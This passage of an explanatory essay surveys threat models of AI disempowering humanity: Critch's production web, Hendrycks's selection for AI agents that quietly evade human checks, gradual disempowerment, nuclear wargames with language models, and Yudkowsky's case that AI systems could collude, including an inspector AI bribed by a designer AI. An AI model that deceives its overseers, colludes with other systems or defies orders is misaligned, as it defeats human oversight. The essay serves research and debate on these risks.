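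Eventually everyone realises that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies keep using up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

### What stays the same when the details change

Critch uses the story to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person catches up. The group still arrives, though different people may lead at different times.

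Critch then changes the story to show that its ending doesn't depend on who does what. In version 1b, AI takes over engineering before management. Version 1c differs more from the original, version 1a, because the banks and governments adapt:

| | Version 1a | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Companies abandon slow banks for digital currencies | Some banks automate and keep the companies as customers |
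| What regulators know | Audits reveal little | Companies and banks file detailed reports |
| Why regulation fails | Governments can't follow what is happening | Countries with strict rules fall behind and loosen them |
| Attempts to stop | People understand the danger too late | Governments could stop the companies only by fighting a civil war, so they don't |
| Ending | People can no longer survive | People can no longer survive |

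Every version has the same competitive pressure to produce. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop. Just as a thermostat keeps a room warm whichever window someone opens, competition keeps production rising whichever job or institution is slowing it down. If human bankers slow production down, companies can bypass them or use banks that have replaced them.

If this is right, shutting down one dangerous company would achieve little, because a competitor would take its place. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure and giving AI systems strong preferences against harming humanity.

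The versions illustrate the idea but don't test it, because Critch wrote them all to end the same way. They also assume that companies almost always adopt the most efficient method. Real companies with a monopoly or loyal customers can stay inefficient for decades, and a public backlash can make automation unprofitable. Version 1c also assumes that countries never agree on common rules, even when the danger is obvious.

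A faster version takes little more than a year. By day 150, software organisations that make deals online have arrangements with almost every major company. By the end of the first year they are giving away 100,000 houses a day, and most people are delighted. Three of the organisations then start building factories that each build five more factories a day. A single factory could become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials. The three divide the Earth into sectors to avoid fighting each other.

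In this version of the argument, the AI systems solve the bargaining problem that could have led them to war, but people still die. A peaceful settlement between AI systems protects people only if at least one of the parties cares about them.

### Workers and horses

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares workers with horses to describe an earlier stage, when people lose their economic value but may still be in charge. Ploughs and carriages made horses more productive, and so more valuable. Tractors and cars then did the same work without horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s.

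So far, machines have mostly raised human wages by making workers more productive. Bostrom predicts that wages will fall to the cost of running an AI system once machines can replace workers entirely. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a study guide to this part of his book, the prediction also assumes that these machines arrive quickly, with little regulation and strong protection of property.

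The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the guide quotes, expects machines to keep complementing people. Doctors might become coaches and motivators, for example, and the people who work best with AI would be rich enough to employ many others. Cowen also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But this principle doesn't guarantee a living wage. Horses could still do some jobs after 1915, for example, but few of those jobs earned enough to cover the cost of their feed.

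People, unlike horses, can own capital. In Bostrom's scenario, the owners of capital, which includes AI systems, receive all the income, and total income is enormous. A person with a modest shareholding could live well without working, while those who own nothing would need charity or public support. The guide therefore suggests that people buy capital before their labour loses its value, and quotes a proposal for governments to give every citizen a portfolio of shares at 18.

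Growth in the number of AI systems could undo even generous support. If every new system were entitled to a share of a common fund, its owner would have a reason to make copies. If a million systems doubled in number every month, there would be about 4 billion after a year, and each person's share would shrink. Bostrom proposes requiring whoever creates a new mind to provide for it.

Low wages alone would therefore not disempower people. If their property and voting rights remain secure, they could become something like a very large leisured class. Anyone who argues that competition could disempower people must also explain why AI systems, or the institutions that use them, would stop respecting those rights.

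### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks gives an evolutionary explanation in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires three things: variation between individuals, a way for traits to carry over to later generations, and traits that affect how many copies an individual leaves. AI systems can have all three, because developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that don't sell.

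Hendrycks expects competition between companies and armed forces to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power, even if nobody wants that outcome. Suppose that 1% of the AI agents in an economy get more done by quietly avoiding human checks, and that their number relative to the other agents grows by 10% each month as a result. They would make up half of all agents after about four years, even if no agent changed its behaviour.

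Selection could also make AI systems safer. People bred wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that suited them, and customers may likewise reject AI systems that deceive them. The result depends on what customers can see. A customer notices immediately if an AI agent is slow, but may never learn that it misled a regulator or a competitor's customers. Competition is most dangerous when harmful behaviour is profitable and hard to detect, or when the harm falls on someone other than the customer.

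### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from the economy to the rest of society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control without any sudden jump in AI capabilities. Voting, protest and consumer choice give people some influence over institutions. People also have influence because institutions can't work without them, and AI could remove this influence even if people could still vote, protest and choose what to buy.

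Companies need workers and customers, so they can't treat people entirely as they like. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. Soldiers may refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd, but an army of obedient machines would remove that risk. Some states that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, and many of them give citizens little say in government.

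Culture depends on people too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, praises its point that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A belief that made everyone stop farming would have died out with its believers. If AI does the farming and also produces most books, films and conversation, harmful beliefs could spread much further before dying out.

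When people lose control in one area, they can lose it faster in others. Suppose AI replaces half a country's workers. The government then gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it has more reason to listen to the companies. The companies use some of their profits to fund persuasive media in favour of automation. Voters persuaded by it elect politicians who relax the rules, and companies replace more workers. People who object can no longer threaten a strike, because few employers need them.

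The early steps may involve people and AI working together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will probably compete with human–AI teams before they compete with AI agents acting alone. If the fastest teams let AI shape their judgement, important work could reflect human values less, even while people nominally still do it. For example, a law firm whose lawyers sign AI-written advice without reading it closely might take clients from a firm whose lawyers check every page.

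### A crisis in a world still run by people

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) asks what could go wrong if many governments and companies still share power at the start, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system has limitless ambitions. Bales therefore sets aside the assumptions behind many stories of an AI takeover.

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales argues that AI could cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth, and that together these could do much more damage than they would separately, perhaps enough to cause a catastrophe.

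In the second and most important step, some of these harms would weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can cause unrest, and repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid did to British hospitals. Rich people may feel little of the damage and so do little about it. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

A weakened society could then lose control to AI through competition, as groups that delegate more to it outperform those that delegate less. Bales argues that the result could be bad even if the AI systems are very capable, because many would promote the narrow interests of one company or country. Many would also pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, instead of what people care about, such as wellbeing. For example, a polluting industrial policy might raise output while making most people's lives worse.

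The crisis could also end in extreme concentration of power, with a few rulers or companies using AI to watch and control everyone else. The world would then have moved from many powers towards a unipolar outcome. Bales adds that an AI takeover would be easier in either case, because AI systems would already hold more power and society would be less able to resist.

Bales aims to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to take seriously, and deliberately focuses on cases where harms outweigh benefits. The paper therefore gives little weight to AI improving cyber defence or helping institutions work better, and can't show how likely a polycrisis is.

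### Does the story need misaligned AI?

Paul Christiano objected that competition alone doesn't explain the production web. A company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders could automate as fully, trade as fast and produce as much as any other. It would give the profits to its shareholders, who could spend them on whatever they valued. If drinking water were running out, an aligned system would work as hard to secure water for its owners as it did to secure electricity for its factories.

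An aligned chief executive, human or AI, would tell the board that the company was heading for disaster. Christiano therefore asked when the shareholders lose control of their money, and which decision by an aligned system causes that loss. He thought the scenario assumed, without saying so, that the companies were misaligned.

One possible answer is that caring about people costs too much. A company that feeds its owners has less to reinvest than one that reinvests everything, so its share of the economy shrinks. Christiano considered this effect very small. Suppose that wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income that its owner saves. If the average saver saves a fraction S and you save s, then by the time the economy has grown G-fold, your share of it has changed by a factor of

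G^(s/S − 1).

If you save 95%, everyone else saves 99% on average, and the economy grows 10,000-fold, you keep about 69% of your original share. Christiano's own rough estimate was half. Either way, people would still be very rich. But the result depends on the gap between the savings rates. If looking after people meant saving only 50%, they would keep about 1%.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this to keep up with competitors. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but the boards never reach an agreement.

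Small errors could then compound. If each decision preserved 99.99% of the board's original intention and nobody corrected the drift, about 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions and almost nothing after a million. But an AI system that wanted to be corrected might notice the drift and ask for help, so the errors needn't accumulate.

Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. Preventing this is a main aim of alignment research. Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Critch calls a system fairly well aligned if it obeys an instruction to stop checking, but Christiano doesn't if the system knows that the result will be terrible for its owners.

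Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether ruthless companies have a large competitive advantage. Critch feared that systems with a simple shared goal, such as raising production, would cooperate better than people with complicated and conflicting values. Christiano asked how that would happen. An American manufacturer that gave its secrets to Chinese competitors to raise world production would lose business to one that sold them, so competition seems to select against that kind of cooperation.

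Another participant doubted that governments would let the process continue, because a few governments control most of the world's AI industry. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. The leaders would then have a strong motive to make a deal, just as nuclear powers have had one to avoid destroying each other. Critch was less confident that governments would stop the process. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance this century that two or more societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

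Christiano seems right that owners can lose everything only if AI systems at some point stop doing what their owners would want. Critch explains why owners might let this happen. The practical dispute is about how much of a burden it is to keep AI systems answerable to people, and whether competitors can agree to accept that burden. Competition won't do much to discourage human oversight that takes an hour a month, but if oversight means approving thousands of decisions a day, companies that keep it will struggle to survive without a rule that applies to everyone.

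Even well-aligned AI systems might not keep people in control, because people want incompatible things. A company's board may want to beat its competitors this year and also to preserve a society where people are in charge. An AI system that faithfully helps with the first goal could undermine the second. *Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether giving everyone a loyal AI adviser would be enough. Advisers might help countries stop an arms race, or they might find cleverer ways to make threats and commitments. Nobody knows whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve when all the parties become more intelligent together.

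Christiano's objection also offers less comfort to people who own no shares. A perfectly aligned company could serve its owners and ignore everybody else.

### Criticism of the gradual account

For this reason, some critics think that gradual disempowerment would end with a few people in charge. One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that AI would stay under human control if developers can prevent serious lying by AI systems, AI systems don't get strong property rights before people can trust them, and no world war breaks out. Owners could then still see what their AI was doing and tell it to do something else.

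This critic asked for a concrete story in which shareholders, dictators and corrupt politicians all lose out while AI systems pursue goals no human shares. If everyone were starving while companies built monuments to AI, a politician could presumably win votes by promising to stop the building. If one of the three conditions failed, the result could be disastrous, but the cause would then be misaligned AI or war, and it might be better to work on those problems directly.

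One of the paper's authors replied that people already fail to control systems they nominally run. Most shareholders know little about what their companies do, and a chief executive who discovers a harmful practice may be unable to end it if every competitor depends on it. But shareholders still receive dividends from companies they don't understand, so the reply is a better explanation of how harmful practices survive than of how all the owners would lose their wealth. Gradual change therefore seems more likely to produce an extreme concentration of power than to leave nobody in control, at least if AI systems remain aligned with their principals, though either outcome could disempower most people.

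Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe how losses of influence reinforce each other but neglect the forces that could slow or reverse them. People who lose their jobs may organise, vote for new parties, boycott products or sabotage machines. A theory that leaves out this resistance presents technology as the main cause of change and people as passive.

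Jedlička stresses that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear that AI will soon replace everyone could cause a political upheaval before AI is able to do so. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity, by analogy with the technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI progress transforms everything. Countries might react differently, so one could restrict AI while another adopted it everywhere.

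This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep control, because resistance can fail or turn into violent conflict. Timing also matters a great deal, since a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy still needs workers. If people notice the danger early, their reaction could change the outcome, but Critch's story depends on cheap goods keeping them content until it is too late.

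*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, is more optimistic about ordinary politics because people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute the income from automation. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these powers weaken as governments stop depending on citizens. Yet people don't lose them as soon as they stop working, and pensioners have a great deal of political influence in many democracies. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and no country has tested whether these powers would last if hardly anyone worked.

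### Would a single system remove the pressure?

A single AI system or government that could overrule all others would remove the competition that drives the production web. It could wait for slow human oversight, because no rival would gain from the delay. It could also impose the same rules everywhere, so companies could not escape regulation by moving to another country, as they do in version 1c. Critch thinks a single power could also cover the Earth with factories, but he thinks competition makes this more likely because it favours whoever produces fastest.

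Selection between AI systems would also weaken if the dominant system controlled which copies existed and what they did, but it might not disappear. A world government could still run its economy through competing companies, and its departments could compete for money and computing power. The government would have the authority to stop harmful competition, but it would have to notice the harm and want to stop it.

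Having a single AI system instead of several competing ones would not remove the other cause of disempowerment, which is that institutions stop needing people. A ruler with an AI workforce and an AI army would not need taxpayers or soldiers any more than competing companies would. Without competitors, the ruler would be free to treat people generously or neglect them.

Rivalry between states protects people partly because they can leave a bad government for a better one. That protection would weaken in a fully automated world, since states would have little economic reason to attract people who produced nothing. The case for a single AI system is therefore strongest where competition forces everyone to do something that none of them wants, and much weaker where those in power have no reason to care about anyone else.

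## How do today's models behave when set against one another?

Researchers have begun to test the third premise, that divergent goals and competition lead to conflict, by pitting language models against each other in wargames and simpler contests. They assign each model a side and a goal, so these experiments do not test the second premise, that goals will diverge.

### Early wargames

Much of this work responds to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each game of its wargame, a single model ran eight fictional countries, which chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started some games in peacetime and others after an invasion or a cyberattack.

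All five models escalated at first, even from a peaceful start, and none became calmer as the game went on. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. But escalation was sometimes sudden, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 12 later models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

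A short instruction can greatly change such results. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model. When they added fewer than 50 words asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before each move, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and nuclear actions fell from about six over ten games to none. They conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. But a government that wants to look tough could probably use an equally short instruction to make a model more aggressive.

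### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models lead two fictional nuclear powers. Alpha has more warheads and better technology, and Beta has a much larger army. On each turn, each model assesses the situation and predicts its rival's next move. It then announces an intended action and separately chooses its actual one, so it can bluff. Both sides move at the same time.

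Each state can choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and other cities. The side that escalates further on a turn generally gains territory, and a large enough gain wins the game. Payne also included accidents. Once a state is at least threatening to consider nuclear weapons, each action has a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. Only the state that had the accident knows it was unintended.

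The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation. Each model has 14 results, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games in Payne's paper, at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones for use against military targets. The press reported this figure widely, for example in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). A King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the same figure for a much milder step, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.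 The paper contains both results, because both sides also made nuclear signals in 95% of games.

The 95% figure for tactical use makes the models look more aggressive than they were, because it counts any game in which a model reached that level even once. Before the last turn of each game, the models reached it in 28 of about 600 choices. The figure also includes threats to destroy cities, which rank above a limited strike on Payne's scale even though no weapon has been fired. Models may therefore have deliberately used a nuclear weapon in fewer than 95% of games.

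All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and a model chose it only once. Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned that the enemy was about to launch and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action (several tactical strikes in one, a final warning in the other), and an accident turned it into all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text explains that it didn't. Payne's shorter account, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), also describes two accidents and one deliberate choice.

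### Concessions, threats and accidents

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence.

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to concede, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, a state that concedes while its rival escalates loses territory, and nothing makes a settlement binding. Fearon asked why rivals fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war, but in this game one side's gain is always the other's loss. A model's refusal to concede here is therefore weak evidence that it would reject a good compromise.

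Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the other side back down. After any nuclear-level action, including signals, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time. After tactical nuclear use or anything more extreme, the paper reports 18% in one place and 14% in another. The models were often right to discount each other's announcements. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but in the middle of the escalation scale, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents had access to this record but failed to adjust.

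The accidents are more worrying than the refusal to concede. They occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, and rivals treated them as deliberate aggression. This kind of misunderstanding could start a flash war. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling a rival that an action had been unintended, but none ever did, although a public statement would have been easy to try. They might have expected a rival to dismiss an apology as a trick, and some thought that seeming reckless would help them.

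### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it reached the tactical nuclear level 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, partly because it treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness.

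In one game, the side holding more territory on turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that it would certainly lose otherwise. It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would face a similar choice, since waiting would also mean losing for good.

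The deadline may not explain the whole change, because these games also had different stories. The open-ended ones were about alliances and shifts in power, while in two of the four with deadlines, the state faced possible destruction. One included the statement that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of time pressure and story. Doing so would require running the same story with and without a deadline.

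### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Payne ran only 21 games, so chance could explain many of the differences between the models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test and got different results. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording. They gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

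About half the scenarios describe a crisis that could escalate. The model can choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers; both of those models are Chinese. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear force in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

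These rates are far lower than Payne's, partly because a game gives a model many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at least once in about 27% of games. Repetition explains only part of the gap, because GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies and reached the tactical level in 64% of Payne's games. Payne's models also faced an opponent that could escalate and gained territory by escalating further than it did, while the benchmark has no opponent and no winner.

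The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. A model's five runs all agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of these prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A government could therefore get different advice if it asked again. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

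Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser might take them into account. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most 8.3 percentage points.

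The arms-control questions more closely resemble deal-making between rivals. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with an agreement in about 70% of their answers, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated in more than half. The limited choice of answers may have exaggerated the refusals. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" in a small follow-up, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed to cooperate on certain conditions.

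### A strike against a defenceless rival

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested several newer models in a more extreme situation. The model advises a nuclear-armed state against one without nuclear weapons, and it must choose a final move after nine rounds of rising tension. A nuclear launch destroys the enemy and wins the game with no risk of retaliation. The model is told that the leadership expects a win, and its instructions don't mention civilians or ethics. The nuclear-armed state's position resembles that of the leader in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, whose rival hasn't finished its defence.

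Touchent varied how much the state needed to launch. Each figure in the table is the share of 30 runs in English in which the model did so:

| Model | Losing badly | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it would have won without launching. But it chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers in the benchmark, and it lost every open-ended game against other models in Payne's tournament because it held back. Its behaviour depends so heavily on the rules and the wording that a single launch rate would mean very little.

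The language of the instructions also changed some results. With Japanese instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 17% of runs instead of 93% when the two sides were level, and never when it was already winning. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs and the loss of millions of lives. In a separate test, telling it to reason in Japanese had a strong effect even when the rest of the prompt was in English. GPT-5.2 launched at least 93% of the time in every language. If two governments used the same model in different languages, it could give one government much more aggressive advice than the other.

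### Cooperation when the game continues

Wargames tend to bring out conflict because they start with a crisis. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, instead used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the earlier example. They ran seven tournaments between language models and simple programs, and recorded almost 32,000 decisions by the models. After each of the first four phases of a tournament, high-scoring players could multiply and low-scoring ones could die out.

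The main variable was q, the chance that a match would end after each round. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the other player betrays it, and then betrays forever. Mutual cooperation earns 3 points a round and a match lasts 1/q rounds on average, so always cooperating earns an average of 3/q. Betraying from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 4 + 1/q. Cooperation is therefore better if q is below 50%.

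Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved roughly as this calculation suggests. It cooperated in 85% of its moves when q was 10%, in 77% when q was 25%, and in only 2% when q was 75%. In the tournament with q at 75%, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and soon died out, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. Their average scores were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move, but the rules magnified small differences. The more ruthless model spread although nobody had set out to favour ruthlessness, which illustrates Hendrycks's point about selection.

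In the final tournament, both models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played mostly against each other, and each match had a 10% chance of ending each round. All three cooperated in 92% to 96% of their moves. Rival models can therefore cooperate when they expect to meet again and neither can destroy the other. A contest for a decisive strategic advantage lacks both features and is closer to the short matches, in which Gemini almost always betrayed its opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and used small models that are now old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence.

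### From wargames to real decisions

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie, who study nuclear wargames, argue that games between language models reveal something about the models but little about how people would act in a crisis. That limitation matters less here, because the question is how AI systems would behave. But a model may behave differently in a game than it would with real weapons.

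One reason is role-play. Payne's instructions describe Beta's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so when Gemini played that leader and wrote that it used unpredictability as a tool, it was partly following instructions. The instructions don't fully explain the models' behavior, since each model played both leaders and the three still behaved differently. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A developer could make such refusals more reliable, but a military customer might ask for a version without them.

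The models' training data may also push them towards escalation. Panda and Reddie point out that the best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. If this explanation is right, better training could reduce the problem.

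It is also unclear whether people would do better in the same games. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to human players. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but people might use one readily in a game, where they risk only losing. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models' answers could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. That is some evidence of a real difference between models and people, but the models tested are old.

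A deployed system would also have other instructions, more information and probably a person who has to approve its advice. The experiments can show how a model tends to behave under a given prompt, and they give good reason not to trust a model with such decisions just because it avoided escalation in one test. They can't establish how likely war between future systems is. None of these studies included Claude Fable 5, which led the rankings in June 2026, or any later model.

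### Several systems or one

None of these experiments compares a world of several AI systems with a world of one. Rivera and colleagues used one model for all eight countries, and Payne's models each played a copy of themselves, but the copies represented rival states. Claude's game against itself ended after seven turns with a threat to destroy cities, while GPT-5.2's lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signals. Using the same model on both sides didn't guarantee peace. The two games had different scenarios, so they don't show which model is safer when it faces a copy of itself.

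*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* comes closest to comparing a world of several AI systems with a world of one. It found more war with three or more players than with two, but even a two-player world is multipolar. A game in which one system controlled both states would be easy to set up and would presumably produce no wars. The number of wars would then be a poor measure of safety, because a single ruler could do great harm to people without fighting a war.

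## Would AI systems check one another or act together against people?

In the wargames, each model faced only rivals. A real multipolar world would also contain billions of people. Some writers expect rivalry between AI systems to keep those people safe, while others expect very capable systems to settle their differences in ways that harm people.

### The case for mutual checks

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, bases this hope on history. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he argues that societies have had little success restraining powerful people by asking them to be good. They have done better by setting them against each other in courts, markets, elections and science, where each has a reason to expose the others' wrongdoing. For example, if a clever lawyer attacks you, you hire another clever lawyer. Brin wants AI systems to hold each other accountable in the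 same way, with rewards for reporting bad behaviour. Each system would need a separate identity that others can check, because a system that can't be told apart from its copies has no reputation to lose.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer for people than one. Some of them would probably be aligned with humanity and could act as its advocates, whereas a single misaligned system would leave people with no advocate. Even if most systems were misaligned, people might have influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. For example, if two opposing groups of AI systems each controlled 45% of the world's computing power and people controlled the other 10%, each group would want people on its side. The main danger they see is that people would become civilian casualties of a long war between AI systems.

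Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more practical case in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a misaligned superintelligence kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. In his reply, which appears in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Buterin objects that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if AI can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, as the scenario assumes, people should also have far better medicine, sensors and software by then.

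Buterin guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so with these defences the average would be one or fewer, and outbreaks would die out. An attacker could design a disease to get around the defences, but Buterin thinks the defences only need to make success uncertain. An AI system that already has a comfortable position might not risk losing it in an attack that could fail.

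Buterin takes a similar view of hacking and manipulation. Like Garfinkel and Dafoe, he thinks tools for finding software flaws could favour defence in the long run. Each person could also have a loyal AI adviser, which might expose manipulative arguments even from a somewhat more capable system. He would still like to slow the arrival of superintelligence, but he considers a single dominant AI dangerous because nobody would have countermeasures if it turned out to be misaligned.

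Kokotajlo shares the worry about a single dominant AI. His main objection is that the defenders would need a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the attacker, and there may not be one. He expects the leading companies to merge with their competitors or drive them out of business. He also expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months, and fears that defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, answered that a takeover would take years because it requires so much physical infrastructure, which would give the defenders time to catch up. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, they disagree about whether the attack time is much longer than the lag.

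Defences can also come late because nobody builds them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked in the same discussion why no AI was available to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Such an AI would have been no harder to build than the chatbots themselves.

### Dividing what people hold

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, doubt that rivalry between AI systems would protect people. Two systems can have opposed goals without either caring about people, and both might gain by taking what people have and sharing it. They set out their wider case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

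Suppose two AI systems each control 10% of the world's resources and people control the other 80%. If the systems act together, they have a 60% chance of taking everything and splitting it equally. If they fail, they lose what they have. By acting together, each system gets an average of 0.6 × 50% = 30% of the world's resources, compared with 10% if they leave people alone. The averages are the same even if one system wants to prove theorems and the other wants to build telescopes.

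Rival states have made bargains like this. Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted each other, but in 1772 they agreed to each take some of Poland's territory, partly to avoid a war among themselves. Small states gain influence by joining coalitions only when larger powers value a small state's support more than its territory.

People would also threaten every existing system, because they could build another superintelligence to compete with them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a reason for a superintelligence to remove people's power even if it has little use for their land or factories. Several systems would share this reason. The systems might not have to kill anyone, since taking control of chip production could be enough, but people would still lose the ability to decide their own future.

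In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky applied the argument to checks between AI systems. Suppose people ask one system to design a complex machine and another to inspect the design, and both secretly want things that people don't. The designer can offer the inspector a share of whatever it gains if the design passes. Systems that could reason reliably about each other's code might not need to discuss the offer. Yudkowsky thinks human-level minds can't coordinate in this last way, so checks that work on weaker systems could stop working on stronger ones.

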